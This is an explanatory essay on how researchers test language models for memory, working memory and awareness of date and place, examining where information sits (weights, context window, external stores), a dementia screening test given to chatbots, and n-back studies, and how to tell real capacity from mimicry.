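# Testing AI systems for memory, learning and awareness of their situation, and telling these from imitation

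## What a test of memory or awareness has to show

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on very large collections of text and produce new text in response to what they receive. Researchers have tested them for abilities that psychologists study in people, such as holding something in mind for a few seconds, remembering it weeks later, learning from practice, and knowing today's date and where one is. These tests are fairly easy to run, but a pass is harder to interpret because a language model can often reach the right answer in a way that no person would.

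Suppose a user starts a chat by saying that her name is Ruth, and ten messages later asks, "What's my name?" The chatbot answers "Ruth". A person would have to remember the name to do this, but the chatbot doesn't, because the software around it resends the whole conversation with every new message. The model therefore processes the sentence containing her name just before it answers. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, calls the interface "stateless" because the programmer always sends the full history.

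Anthropic adds that the programmer, rather than Claude, may have written earlier replies in that history. A tester could therefore insert a reply in which the model recommends a restaurant, later ask which restaurant it recommended, and get an answer that matches the transcript even though the model never made the recommendation. The model's task is the same whether the transcript is forged or genuine.

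### Where the information sits

An AI system can hold Ruth's name in three places. The *weights* are the numbers inside the model that are set during training and normally stay fixed while people use it. The *context window* is the text the model can read at one time, including the conversation so far. Anthropic's *Context windows* contrasts it with the text used in training and compares it to a working memory. An *external store* is files or a database outside the model, from which software copies saved text back into the context window.

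| Place | What writes to it | How long it lasts | Effect of a new session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training, and any later retraining or editing by the developer | Until the developer changes the model | None |
| Context window | The user, the company running the product, its software, and the model's own replies | One request; the software must supply the text again for the next | Clears it, apart from whatever the software puts back |
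| External store | The software, or the model by way of a tool | Until a person or a rule deletes it | None, but the saved text has no effect until the software copies it back |

In the example, the name was only in the context window. If Ruth had started a new chat, the chatbot would have had no record of it, unless the product also kept notes about its users.

Products increasingly hide this. Anthropic is testing message threads that keep a conversation on its own servers, so that the programmer sends only what is new. A thread expires five minutes after its last request. OpenAI's guide to conversation state describes each text request as "independent and stateless", but OpenAI also offers conversation objects that a programmer can pick up again in another session or on another device. To a user, the model seems to remember. Yet when a programmer links a new response to earlier ones, OpenAI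 still bills all the earlier input as input, which suggests that the model is processing the old text again.

A *harness* is the software that decides what a model sees, what gets saved and which tools the model has. According to Anthropic, the harness in its programming assistant, Claude Code, loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of saved notes, whichever comes first, into the context window, along with the working directory, the operating system and other facts about the machine. If the answer to a memory question were on line 201, the model would start without it, and a failure might reflect the loading rule more than the model.

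A harness also supplies the *system prompt*, text that the operator (the company or person running the product) places in the context window before the user writes. It often includes the date. Anthropic's *System prompts* once gave the current date as its example of what Claude's apps supply at the start of every conversation, but newer wording mentions Anthropic's current models and products instead. Programmers who call the model directly do not get these prompts, so the same model may name the day correctly in the app and have no way of knowing it elsewhere. This matters a good deal for tests of situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its present circumstances, and its ability to act on that knowledge.

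A fact can also move from the context window to the weights between versions of a model. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that the system prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president of the United States, because the model would otherwise deny it. Anthropic dropped the statement for Claude 4.7. Willison attributes this to the newer model's later training cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contain little or nothing. If he is right, both versions would have given a user the same answer about who was president, but Claude 4.6 would have taken it from its context window and Claude 4.7 from its weights.

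Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, define memory broadly as a persistent state that is written during training or use, that the system can address later, and that stably influences its outputs. This includes the model's weights (parametric memory), the text in the context window and the internal activity it produces (contextual memory), and any external store whose contents reach the model and affect its outputs (external memory). They add a fourth kind, procedural or episodic memory, for structured records of past events that a system replays across sessions, though in practice it often uses the same mechanisms as external stores.

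They also give rules for telling the kinds of memory apart. If the model still answers reliably with retrieval, tools and saved sessions switched off, the answer came from the weights. If the model can use the information only when it is in the current text, and does better or worse depending on where it appears, the answer came from the context window. If the answer depends on passages that a search retrieved and the system can cite, the memory is external. A single tool result within one turn does not count as memory unless the system saves it and uses it again, so a chatbot that just looks up the date has not remembered it.

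Zhang and colleagues admit that the rules leave a gray area. A retrieved document has to enter the context window before the model can use it, and it is then both external and contextual memory. They advise measuring separately whether the system found the right document, whether the answer kept to it, and how well the model used it once it was in the context window.

Although this definition calls memory "persistent", Zhang and colleagues set no minimum duration and include contextual memory, which they describe as transient. Almost any chatbot therefore has memory on their terms, so saying that a system has memory is not very informative without saying where the memory is held and how long it lasts. Researchers also disagree on the labels. *Cognitive Memory in Large Language Models* (Shan, Luo and colleagues, 2025) likens the context window to human short-term memory, which the model usually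 "loses" when the session ends, and places long-term memory mainly in external databases. Zhang and colleagues would also count much of what is stored in the weights as long-term memory. There is a separate dispute over whether notes kept outside a model are its own memory at all.

### From a definition to a test

A tester needs something narrower than this, an *operational definition*, which defines a capacity by the procedure that measures it and the result that counts as having it. For example, "A system has short-term memory if it can repeat a name after ten further messages." Such definitions are attractive because two laboratories can run the same procedure and agree on the outcome.

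Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, explains this drawback with the Turing test, in which a human judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If "intelligent" simply means "passes the Turing test", the test can never be wrong. It is then absurd to ask whether a machine that passed is really intelligent, or whether one that failed did so for some irrelevant reason, even though a careful tester would want to ask both questions.

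Psychologists have a term for what such a definition takes for granted. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the capacity it is named after. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell put the worry plainly in a remark that the journalist Ananya, in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, quotes: a machine that beats people on a benchmark named after an ability has not thereby beaten them at the ability. (A benchmark is a standard set of test questions.)

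Ananya describes a case where researchers could estimate how much of a model's score came from something other than the ability being tested. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense, consists of paired sentences. In one pair, a tree crashes through a roof, and the owner must get "it" removed in one sentence and repaired in the other. The model has to say what "it" refers to. RoBERTa, a language model, had scored above 80 percent in some cases. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave it nonsensical versions of the sentences, which nobody could be expected to answer, and it still got at least 60 percent right, where guessing yields 50. Word associations made some answers easy to guess, since ordinary text mentions repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees. By a rough estimate, a third of the model's margin over guessing had nothing to do with common sense.

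### Right answers by another route

*Behavioural mimicry* means producing the outputs that normally indicate a capacity without using that capacity, for example by repeating patterns from training text. It is much older than language models. Block describes a program, published by Joseph Weizenbaum in 1966, that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. It also stored sentences containing the word "my". If a user had said that her boyfriend made her come here, and later typed a remark with no keyword in it, the program would ask whether the remark had anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. This made it seem like a therapist who had been listening closely, which it was not. But it did store what the user had typed, and would rightly have passed a simple recall test. A claim that a system is only mimicking should therefore specify which capacity it lacks.

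Block's own argument takes the idea to its limit. He starts from the best behavioural definition of intelligence he can find, the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, and then describes a machine that chooses its replies from a list of conversations. An hour of typing allows only a finite number of conversations, so a large and well-funded team could in principle list every one in which the machine's side makes sense. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the next line. After each further remark, it repeats the process with the conversations that match everything typed so far.

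Such a machine would respond sensibly to anything for an hour. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because people thought of every line in advance. He concludes that no behaviour, actual or possible, is enough for intelligence, and that it matters how the behaviour is produced.

The obvious objection is that the machine would be too large to build. Block supposes, arbitrarily, that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's test uses about a hundred of them. That makes (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he is disputing a claim about what intelligence *is*, and one logically possible counterexample refutes such a claim, whether or not anyone could build it. Another objection is that the machine works only for tests of limited length. Block replies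 that no human could pass an endless test either, because people die.

The example is less of a problem for tests of memory, though, than for tests of intelligence. The machine chooses its next line by matching everything that has come before, so it needs some record of the conversation. If Ruth gives her name at the start and asks for it ten messages later, the machine answers correctly because of what she typed, which is memory by Zhang and colleagues' definition. Block remarks that the whole point of the machine is "to substitute memory for intelligence". The example is a bigger problem for tests of awareness. Stored replies soon go out of date, but Block suggests that the programmers could rewrite them from time to time to imitate knowledge of current events. An operator who puts today's date into a system prompt does something similar.

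Block's machine is imaginary, but in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) argue from how real systems come about. In their account, mimicry involves an original, a mimic and a receiver. Monarch butterflies are toxic, and birds learn to avoid their wing pattern. Viceroy butterflies have a similar pattern because birds avoid it, whether or not viceroys are toxic themselves. Similarly, the maker of a toy that says "hello" chose the sound because children take it for a greeting, though the toy has no intention to greet anyone.

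Language models are more complicated, but Schwitzgebel and Pober think they have this structure too. Initial training rewards a model only for matching human text. When ChatGPT writes that the capital of California is Sacramento, the simplest explanation is that people write this and that readers will interpret it as they would human writing. A person who writes that sentence nearly always knows the fact, but Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that the sentence alone doesn't justify inferring that the model knows it too.

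This reasoning is about consciousness, but it applies to memory with little change. People who write "of course I remember our talk last Tuesday" usually do remember it, but a model trained on such sentences can write one to someone it has never talked to.

Schwitzgebel and Pober's argument shifts the burden of proof. Anyone who credits a mimic with a capacity must either find direct evidence of it or show that the behaviour could not occur without it. They do not claim that a mimic must lack what it mimics; a viceroy butterfly might happen to be toxic to some predators. Later training complicates the argument, because models that developers also reward for correct answers and completed tasks are no longer pure mimics.

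That last option is hard to use for consciousness but quite easy to use for memory. Suppose a tester gives a chatbot a random ten-digit number on Monday and asks for it in a new session on Friday. A guess would be right once in ten billion tries, so a correct answer shows that the number was stored somewhere between the sessions, and the only open question is where. Schwitzgebel and Pober similarly remark that the obvious way for an evolved organism to act reliably as if it had a long-term memory is to have one.

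The same reasoning offers a reply to Block, at least for existing machines, because none of them stores 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations. When the tester draws questions from a range too wide for anyone to have stored the answers, a high score is evidence, though not proof, that the system isn't relying on stored answers. The strength of that evidence depends a lot on the choice of questions. Block points out that most people ramble, misread and get bored in a long conversation, so a modest table of replies combined with a few of Weizenbaum's tricks might do as well. A good tester picks cases in which a shortcut and the real capacity lead to different answers.

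Addition in base nine is an example of this. In ordinary arithmetic 27 + 62 is 89, but in base nine, where a column carries over at nine instead of ten, it is 100. Ananya reports that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, did better than chance on both versions and far better on the ordinary one. It had apparently learned something about addition, but it also relied heavily on familiar kinds of sums. The method is still good, though the model and its score are now out of date.

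### Wrong answers from a capable system

A test can also miss an ability that a system has. Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky distinguish *competence*, what a system is able to do, from *performance*, what it does on a particular occasion. Block reports Chomsky's view that the human mechanisms for language can handle sentences of any length, and that people stumble over very long ones because of distraction, boredom or limited memory. Block similarly distinguishes the capacity to behave in some way from the disposition to do so. A paralysed person and someone pretending to be stupid both still have the capacity to answer questions.

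A chatbot can also remember something and fail to show it. OpenAI warns that text beyond the limit of the context window may get cut off, and the limit includes the tokens (words or pieces of words) that some models use for reasoning before they answer. A model could work out the answer "Ruth" and run out of room before stating it. An operator's system prompt might also forbid repeating personal details, in which case a polite refusal would look like forgetting. In both cases, a scorer would mark the answer wrong for a reason unrelated to memory.

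Other failures are harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues cite repeated findings that models make poor use of information in the middle of a very long text, even when the whole text fits in the context window. They distinguish "visible" information from "usable" information. If a model misses a name on page 200 but finds it on page 400, whether it has a poor memory or a good memory with a retrieval problem depends on the operational definition of memory. A tester who always puts the name in the same place won't discover that the result depends on position.

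The distinction is also open to abuse, since an enthusiast can explain away any failure as a slip in performance. Block argues that saying what a system could do under ideal conditions requires a theory of its inner mechanisms and of what interferes with them. Anyone who excuses a failed test should likewise name the obstacle and predict that the score will recover once it is removed. If the reply was cut off, a tester can easily check this by allowing a longer reply and asking again.

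### Five checks

A *no-memory baseline* is a system's score when the tester withholds the information it is meant to remember. If Ruth asks a chatbot the name of her dog, which she has never mentioned, and it correctly guesses "Max", the question was too easy to measure memory. Zhang and colleagues recommend such a run, with all outside evidence and tools disabled, as the reference point for tests of the other sorts of memory.

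At the opposite end, a *full-context baseline* is the score of a model that has the entire history in its context window and no memory system. If such a model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly using all of Ruth's old chats, and a product that keeps notes about her gets 68, the notes have lost very little. Most of the wrong answers must have another cause, perhaps the questions themselves.

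A *removal test* takes away one possible source of an answer to see whether the system still gives it. For example, a tester might delete the line in which Ruth gives her name, then ask the chatbot for her name again. If it still says "Ruth", it is getting the name from somewhere else, such as a saved profile or an email address further down the page.

A *changed surface form* puts the same problem in different words or a different format, so that a memorized pattern no longer fits. For example, instead of introducing herself, Ruth might paste in a letter signed with her name and then ask whom the reply should be addressed to. Ananya describes a test of language understanding in which Erik Arakelyan and colleagues reworded sentences without changing their meaning. Models of the time changed as many as 58 percent of their decisions on sentences from outside their training data.

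The most direct check is *intervention on the model's internal activity*, in which researchers change the numbers a model computes as it works and see how this affects the answer. They might run the conversation once with "Ruth" and once with "Anna", then copy the activity that followed "Anna" into the run with "Ruth". If the chatbot now answers "Anna", that activity carried the name. Interventions can also help locate what is in the weights. Zhang and colleagues report that tampering with certain layers of a model substantially damages its recall of facts. A crude intervention may break something else, so researchers need to confirm that the rest of the model's behaviour is unchanged. They also need access to the model's internals, which the companies behind the best-known chatbots generally do not give outsiders.

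## A dementia screening test given to chatbots

The Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) is a 10- to 15-minute test that helps doctors spot early signs of dementia. It covers memory and whether patients know the date and where they are. Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz (2024), two neurologists and a data scientist, gave it to five chatbots: OpenAI's ChatGPT 4 and 4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Google's Gemini 1.0 and 1.5. Their paper, *Age against the machine*, appeared in the medical journal *The BMJ*.

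The researchers used the chatbots' public websites and gave them the same instructions that patients get. They typed the instructions so that they wouldn't mistake poor speech recognition for poor thinking. They had to adapt some items. For example, patients tap each time the examiner reads out the letter A, but the chatbots got the letters in writing and marked each A with an asterisk or printed the word "tap". The maximum score is 30, and doctors generally consider 26 or above normal.

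| Items (maximum points) | ChatGPT 4 | ChatGPT 4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.0 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating digits (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Recalling five words (5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Date and place (6) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Connecting circles, copying a cube, drawing a clock (5) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| All other items (12) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| Total (30) | 25 | 26 | 25 | 16 | 22 |

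Only ChatGPT 4o reached 26, and Dayan and colleagues described the rest as showing signs of mild cognitive impairment. ChatGPT 4o scored one point more than ChatGPT 4, for copying a cube, which it managed only after the researchers told it to draw the cube with typed characters.

*The BMJ* traditionally runs light-hearted research at Christmas, and this article appeared in its 2024 Christmas issue. The article suggested, for example, that Gemini might have "rapidly progressing dementia", because version 1.0 scored six points below a version released less than a year later, but it also stated that such language was a metaphor. Some coverage did not convey the joke. BMJ Group's press release, *Almost all leading AI chatbots show signs of cognitive decline*, mentioned the Christmas issue without explaining it, and HealthDay's *Chatbot "Brains" May Slow with Age* (2024) said that AI programs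 "appear to develop cognitive impairment as they age". *Age against the machine*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, remarked that several mass-media outlets had apparently missed the irony.

Dayan later replied that many critics had taken the framing too literally, but that he did mean the study seriously. Live Science first reported the study without the criticism, and its editors later added quotes from the exchange to the article, *Older AI models show signs of cognitive decline, study shows*. The scores are still worth examining for what each test item measured.

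### The digits and the five words

In the digit span item, the examiner reads a short series of digits aloud for the patient to repeat, then another to repeat backwards. The patient has to remember them because the sound is gone once the examiner stops speaking. Typed digits stay in the context window, so a chatbot can copy them. Reversing them takes some processing, but the digits are still available.

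All five chatbots got full marks on this item, which was easy because they didn't have to hold any digits in memory. Laboratory tests of short-term memory have the same problem. Dayan and colleagues say the scores were to be expected, since people at their peak age manage about 10.5 digits on average, while even an old iPhone performs 600 billion operations per second. But a processor's speed has little to do with how many digits it can hold.

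Delayed recall is the part of the test that looks most like remembering. *Agentic Cognitive Profiling* (2026) describes the test's Hong Kong version, in which the examiner gives the patient five words, moves on to other items, and asks for the words again after about five minutes. The delay matters for a patient, who has to remember the words while doing arithmetic and naming animals, but not for a language model, which does nothing between messages. The amount of text between the list and the question could matter, but a ten-minute test produces very little, so the five words were almost certainly still in the context window when ChatGPT and Claude repeated them. This counts as memory in the broad sense that Zhang and colleagues use, but a chatbot that could retain nothing beyond the current text would have passed just as easily.

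A model might also pass because the word list was in its training text. The researchers used version 8.1 of the MoCA, which they got from the test's official website, so the list may have been included. Doctors worry about patients' familiarity with the test too. *Evaluating the predictive accuracy of cognitive screeners BAMCOG and MoCA*, a study of people having a heart valve replaced, used version 8.1 before surgery, two other versions on the first and third days afterwards, and 8.1 again only on the seventh.

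One of the additional tests Dayan and colleagues ran gave direct evidence that a chatbot already knew the test material. They showed the chatbots a Navon figure, a large letter H made up of small letter S's, which doctors use to see whether a patient notices the whole as well as the parts. Gemini identified the H and also recognised the picture as a Navon figure. The researchers comment that this "may call for different scoring". Anyone who knows the name of the figure knows to look for a big letter, so the answer doesn't show that Gemini noticed the whole shape unprompted. A large T made of small X's would have been a better test, though a chatbot could still recognise it as the same kind of puzzle.

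The researchers could easily have run a no-memory baseline for the word list by opening a new chat and asking for the five words on the MoCA without supplying them, but they do not report doing so. Using five random words would have been even easier.

The two Gemini failures are harder to explain than the passes. Gemini 1.0 first avoided the question and then reported difficulty with memory. Gemini 1.5 recalled none of the words until the researchers gave it hints, and then produced all five according to the article's text, or four according to its table. If the words were in the context window, a model that could copy digits should have been able to copy them. The website may have stopped resending the start of the conversation, or the model may have had the words but produced a stock disclaimer about its memory, learned in training. The researchers could have told these explanations apart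 by pasting the list back in just before asking the question again.

Gemini 1.5's recovery of the words after hints suggests that they were available and the model had failed to use them. But hints also make guessing easier. A chatbot that had never seen the list might well say "red" if told that one of the words was a colour. Giving the same hints in a new chat would show how many words the model could guess. The MoCA gives no points for words recalled with hints, so this check wouldn't have changed the score, but it would have helped explain the zero for recall. Five points for recall would have raised Gemini 1.5's total from 22 to 27, above the pass mark.

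### The date

In medicine, *orientation* is a patient's awareness of who and where they are and of what is going on around them. Doctors usually test it by asking about the patient's own details, the time and the place, according to MedLink, a neurology reference work. The MoCA has six orientation questions, worth one point each, which ask for the date, month, year, day of the week, place and city.

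All five chatbots earned the four points for time. Their weights do not change from day to day, so the date must have come from somewhere else. The most likely source is the system prompt, because Dayan and colleagues used the companies' own websites, and Anthropic, at least, has supplied the date that way. The researchers do not report what text the companies added, so for ChatGPT and Gemini this is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

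The question about the date is meant to find patients who have lost track of time. A chatbot can answer it by reading the date in its system prompt, but a patient could also answer it by reading the date on a card, and the doctor would learn mainly that she could read. The chatbot's answer is still worth something, because people get the date from their phones too, and a product that reliably has the date available is more useful than one that doesn't. If a chatbot gets the date wrong, the likely cause is a missing line in its system prompt, which an engineer could fix without changing the model.

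To show where the answer came from, the researchers could have run a removal test, asking the same models the same questions through the developer interface (API), without the companies' system prompts. A model might still estimate the year from patterns in its training text, but it could hardly name the day of the week except by luck.

### The place

Gemini 1.5 was the only chatbot to give its location. The others turned the question back on the examiner. Claude replied that the place and city "would depend on where you, the user, are located at the moment". Dayan and colleagues gave no points for this and noted that patients with dementia often do the same.

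Claude's reply was arguably the best answer available to it. A company typically runs a popular model on many machines, often in several data centres, and two messages in one conversation may go to different machines. The model's weights contain no information about which machine is producing the current reply. A patient taking the test is in one place and can usually see where that is.

Dayan and colleagues do have an argument against this. Some chatbots said they were not physical beings, which the researchers call obviously wrong, since language models run on servers in actual buildings. They are right about the servers, but a chatbot could accept the correction without knowing which building it runs in, and so still be unable to name a city.

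It is also unclear what the correct answer was. If it was the data centre's location, the examiners needed to find out which data centre had handled Gemini 1.5's reply, and they describe no such check. If it was the examiner's location, Claude had correctly explained what the answer depended on and lacked only that location. Gemini 1.5 may have had it, because some operators give their models the user's approximate location, and in that case it earned its two extra points by giving the examiner's location rather than its own.

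With those two points, ChatGPT 4 and Claude would each have scored 27, and three of the five chatbots would have passed. The scoring also rewards guessing. A chatbot that names a large city at random gains a point if it is right and loses nothing if it is wrong, while one that admits it doesn't know always gets zero, even though its reply is more accurate. This hardly matters for patients in a clinic, because a healthy person knows the answer.

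### Why the pass mark does not carry over

A score of 26 is meaningful for patients because researchers have compared MoCA scores with diagnoses that doctors made by other means. According to figures cited in *Evaluating the predictive accuracy of cognitive screeners BAMCOG and MoCA*, the test detects 81 to 93 percent of elderly people at memory clinics who have mild cognitive impairment and correctly clears 74 to 89 percent of those who don't. Nobody has made a comparable check on chatbots. It would require chatbots known to be impaired and others known to be healthy, and it is hard to say what would count as either.

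The individual items also depend on facts about people. People forget things over a few minutes, and forget more when the brain systems that form new memories are failing. They can see the room they are in, and they have lived through the days before the test. A doctor can take these facts for granted and treat a wrong answer as a sign that something is wrong with the patient. None of them holds for a chatbot, so the same wrong answer could just as well come from the website's software or from the question.

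Aya Awwad, a research fellow at Mass General Hospital in Boston, raised a related objection in a letter quoted by Live Science. She argued that spatial reasoning and self-orientation do not fit the text-based design of language models, and that weakness in them is irrelevant to work the models might do in a hospital, such as summarising medical literature. Dayan replied that he and his colleagues wanted to show how human cognition differs from the way models process information, so they had questioned the chatbots as they would question people. This is a reasonable aim, and the failures at drawing do reveal a difference. But using the same instructions doesn't guarantee that the test measures the same thing, because recalling five typed words can require quite different abilities from recalling five spoken ones.

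A language model can score like a patient with cognitive impairment because it has been told to act like one. *LETGAMES* (2026), a later paper on computer-generated games for people with cognitive impairment, used simulated patients, some played by humans and others by language models. To check that the performances were realistic, it gave the simulated patients a version of the MoCA for blind people and the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), another common dementia screen, and found that the scores were consistent with their roles. It first removed every item that depended on vision, geography or the current time, which left 16 possible points on the MoCA and 19 on the MMSE. This avoids asking a text-only system where it is, but a pass mark for a shortened test needs its own evidence, even for people.

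A simpler problem with the claim about ageing is that Dayan and colleagues compare different chatbots, calling one "older" if its developer released it earlier. This is like concluding that the older of two people has declined without knowing how well he did when he was young. Aaron Sterling, the head of a medical data company, and Roxana Daneshjou of Stanford pointed out in another letter that the researchers would have needed to test the same models repeatedly over time. A commenter on Language Log distinguished impairment, which is a state, from decline, which is a process. Since a model's weights normally stay fixed, Gemini 1.0 probably did just as badly on the test when it was released. A company might change the software around a model, and a repeat test could detect that, but this would be a change in the product rather than ageing.

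*Screening cognitive assessments (MMSE, CDT, MoCA) of eight large language models*, a later preprint by other researchers, tests newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and adds the MMSE and a separate clock-drawing test to the MoCA. It reports finding no earlier study of this kind, so it seems to have missed the one in *The BMJ*. Newer models may well draw better clocks, and progress on such items would be informative. A higher total score would be harder to interpret, since a company could add two points by putting the user's city in the system prompt. *Cognitive Assessment of Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper, takes a more promising approach. It uses ideas from neuropsychological tests to build tasks for language models, instead of giving them a complete test designed for patients.

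## Short-term memory measured with the n-back task

The *n-back task*, which Wayne Kirchner introduced in 1958, requires more than copying, which is enough for a chatbot to pass the digit item in the dementia test. People see a series of letters one at a time and say whether each letter is the same as the one *n* steps earlier. In 2-back, they compare the third letter with the first, the fourth with the second, and so on.

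| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | K | T | K | R | R | D | R | D | D | M |
| 2-back answer | – | – | match | no | no | no | match | match | no | no |
| 1-back answer | – | no | no | no | match | no | no | no | match | no |

A person doing 2-back on this sequence has K and T in mind when the second K appears. She compares it with the first K, answers "match", drops the first K, and now has T and K in mind. Then R appears. She compares it with T, answers "no match", drops T, and keeps K and R. She has to store two letters, keep them in order, and replace one of them at every step. Psychologists call holding information while working on it *working memory*, and they use the n-back task because it requires both at once.

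The fifth and ninth letters are *lures*. Each repeats the letter from one step back instead of two. Someone who remembers a recent R but has lost track of its position will wrongly answer "match".

### A limit like a person's

Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave the task to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. They made 50 sequences of 24 letters for each of 1-back, 2-back and 3-back, and sent the letters one per message. The model had to reply "m" for a match and a dash otherwise.

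Eight letters in each sequence were matches and 16 were not, so a model that always replied with a dash would have been right two-thirds of the time. To avoid rewarding this, the researchers relied on *d′* ("d-prime"), which compares how often a model reports a match when there is one with how often it does so when there isn't. A d′ of 0 means that the answers carry no information about which letters are matches. A model that catches 69 percent of the matches and wrongly reports a match on 31 percent of the other letters has a d′ of about 1. At 84 and 16 percent, d′ is about 2.

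At 1-back, ChatGPT's d′ was above 1 on all 50 sequences. It was lower at 2-back but still clearly above 1 overall, and it fell to around 1 at 3-back. Gong and colleagues defined a model's capacity as the value of *n* at which d′ drops to about 1, so ChatGPT's capacity was about 3. People's performance typically drops at 3-back too, and the researchers called the limit "strikingly similar to that of humans". They suggested that it might come from the model's architecture, and that the underlying mechanisms might partly resemble those in humans.

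The model's capacity stayed at around 3 when it was told after each letter whether it had been right, or when it was asked to explain its reasoning. In a spatial version of the task, the model had to track an X moving around a three-by-three grid of typed characters, and its scores again fell as *n* rose.

A memory limit is a poor explanation for the results of one variant, in which the researchers surrounded each letter with symbols such as # and % that the model was supposed to ignore. The model's d′ was only about 1 even at 1-back. The researchers compared this to the effect of distractions on people, but 1-back requires remembering only one letter, so the model may have had trouble picking the letter out of the symbols.

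The results for the other models raise a similar doubt. GPT-4 scored a d′ above 1 on all 30 of its 3-back sequences, and the researchers did not look for its limit because the tests were too expensive. Six smaller open-source models did badly, but none did significantly worse at 3-back than at 1-back. If they were short of memory, they should have done better at 1-back, where there is less to remember.

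ChatGPT now runs on other models, so the scores no longer describe the current system. The study is still useful because of the objections other researchers raised to it.

### Doing a different task

Experimenters usually explain the n-back task to human participants and run a few practice rounds before starting. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, suspected that some models had not understood what to do. They reused the ChatGPT study's sequences but asked each model to name the two letters it was comparing, as in "k and a are different", so a wrong answer showed which letter the model had looked up. Each test began with a complete worked example.

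| Models | Correct letter, 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B and 32B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 9–15% | 8–22% |
| Gemma 2 27B, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 51–57% | 36–43% |
| Qwen 2 72B, Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 81–99% | 84–93% |

Hu and Lewis studied one model from each group more closely. The weakest, Qwen 1.5 14B, did the 1-back task whether they asked for 2-back or 3-back, giving the letter one step back almost every time.

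Someone who does 1-back throughout the ten-letter sequence above gets every 1-back answer right. If her answers are scored as 2-back, starting from the third letter, she misses all three matches and reports two false ones, at the fifth and ninth letters. She gets three right out of eight, worse than tossing a coin. Both false matches are on lures, so a psychologist who saw only her answers would probably conclude that she remembered the letters but kept confusing their order. Her memory was fine, and a clearer explanation of the task might have corrected all her errors.

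Hu and Lewis gave Qwen 1.5 14B that explanation. They cut the sequences to four letters, corrected every mistake, and planned to stop once the model got two sequences in a row completely right, but it never did in ten attempts. Since it could hardly have run out of memory after four letters, they concluded that it did not understand the task.

Gemma 2 27B, from the middle group, usually began with 2-back but had drifted to 1-back by about halfway through. Its own mistakes seem to have caused the drift, since it became more likely to continue giving 1-back answers when the researchers planted them in the record of its earlier replies. The model was apparently following the example of its previous answers rather than the instructions, which were still in its context window. This could still be called a kind of memory failure, since people also lose track of instructions. Hu and Lewis report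 that GPT-3.5 Turbo drifted in the same way, which would explain at least part of the decline in the ChatGPT study.

Llama 3.1 70B kept to the task. It found the right letter 75 percent of the time at 8-back, 66 percent at 9-back and 57 percent at 10-back. When it first saw worked examples of every easier version, these figures rose to 80, 80 and 72 percent, and its answers of "identical" or "different" were right 90, 90 and 85 percent of the time. All these percentages correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 1,200, or 50 sequences of 24 letters, so they seem to include the opening letters, for which the correct reply is just that there is no earlier letter to compare. That makes them slightly too high as a measure of memory, but few people could do 8-back at all.

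The way a tester explains the task can also lower a capable model's score. When Hu and Lewis replaced the long worked example with short practice rounds and feedback, which is closer to how psychologists test people, Llama 3.1 70B's score on 3-back fell from 93 to 62 percent. A laboratory that copied the human procedure would have reported a much worse memory. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, try to reduce this problem by running every test with 30 combinations of wording and layout. They also argue that any single experiment is weak evidence about a mental process, because the result may come from the materials or the procedure.

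The problem persists in some newer models. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. On 1-back to 3-back combined, people were right 87 percent of the time, GPT-5.4 93 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 98 percent. Llama 3.3 70B scored 32 percent, and one version of Qwen3 30B scored zero. There are only two possible answers, so a system with no memory would beat both of those low scores by guessing. The model that scored zero probably misread the instructions or replied in the wrong format.

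Another condition in the same study supports this. Wang and colleagues built software that lets a model keep only four short notes and answer only from them, to make its memory more like a person's. Under this limit, the Qwen model's score rose from zero to 85 percent and Llama's from 32 to 87 percent. Taking away most of a system's memory should not improve its score on a memory test, so something other than limited memory must have lowered the unrestricted scores. Those scores also contradict Wang and colleagues' description of all the models as nearly perfect without the limit.

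### The letters are still there

Even a model that understands the task differs from a person doing it, because the earlier letters stay in its context window, as the digits do in the dementia test. This is like giving a person the letters on a sheet of paper, and few psychologists would call 3-back with a written list a test of working memory. To find out whether a model can hold something in mind, a tester would have to keep the answer out of the text.

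The score still measures how well a model doing 3-back from a written list can find the right place in the list, move on by one place with every new letter, and ignore the same letter when it appears nearby. Models that can repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, as those in de Langis and colleagues' experiments did, may be bad at this. The skill also matters in ordinary use. A hospital record might list a patient's blood pressure as 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. A model that reads the whole record and reports 128 as the latest figure is wrong, even though it has not forgotten anything.

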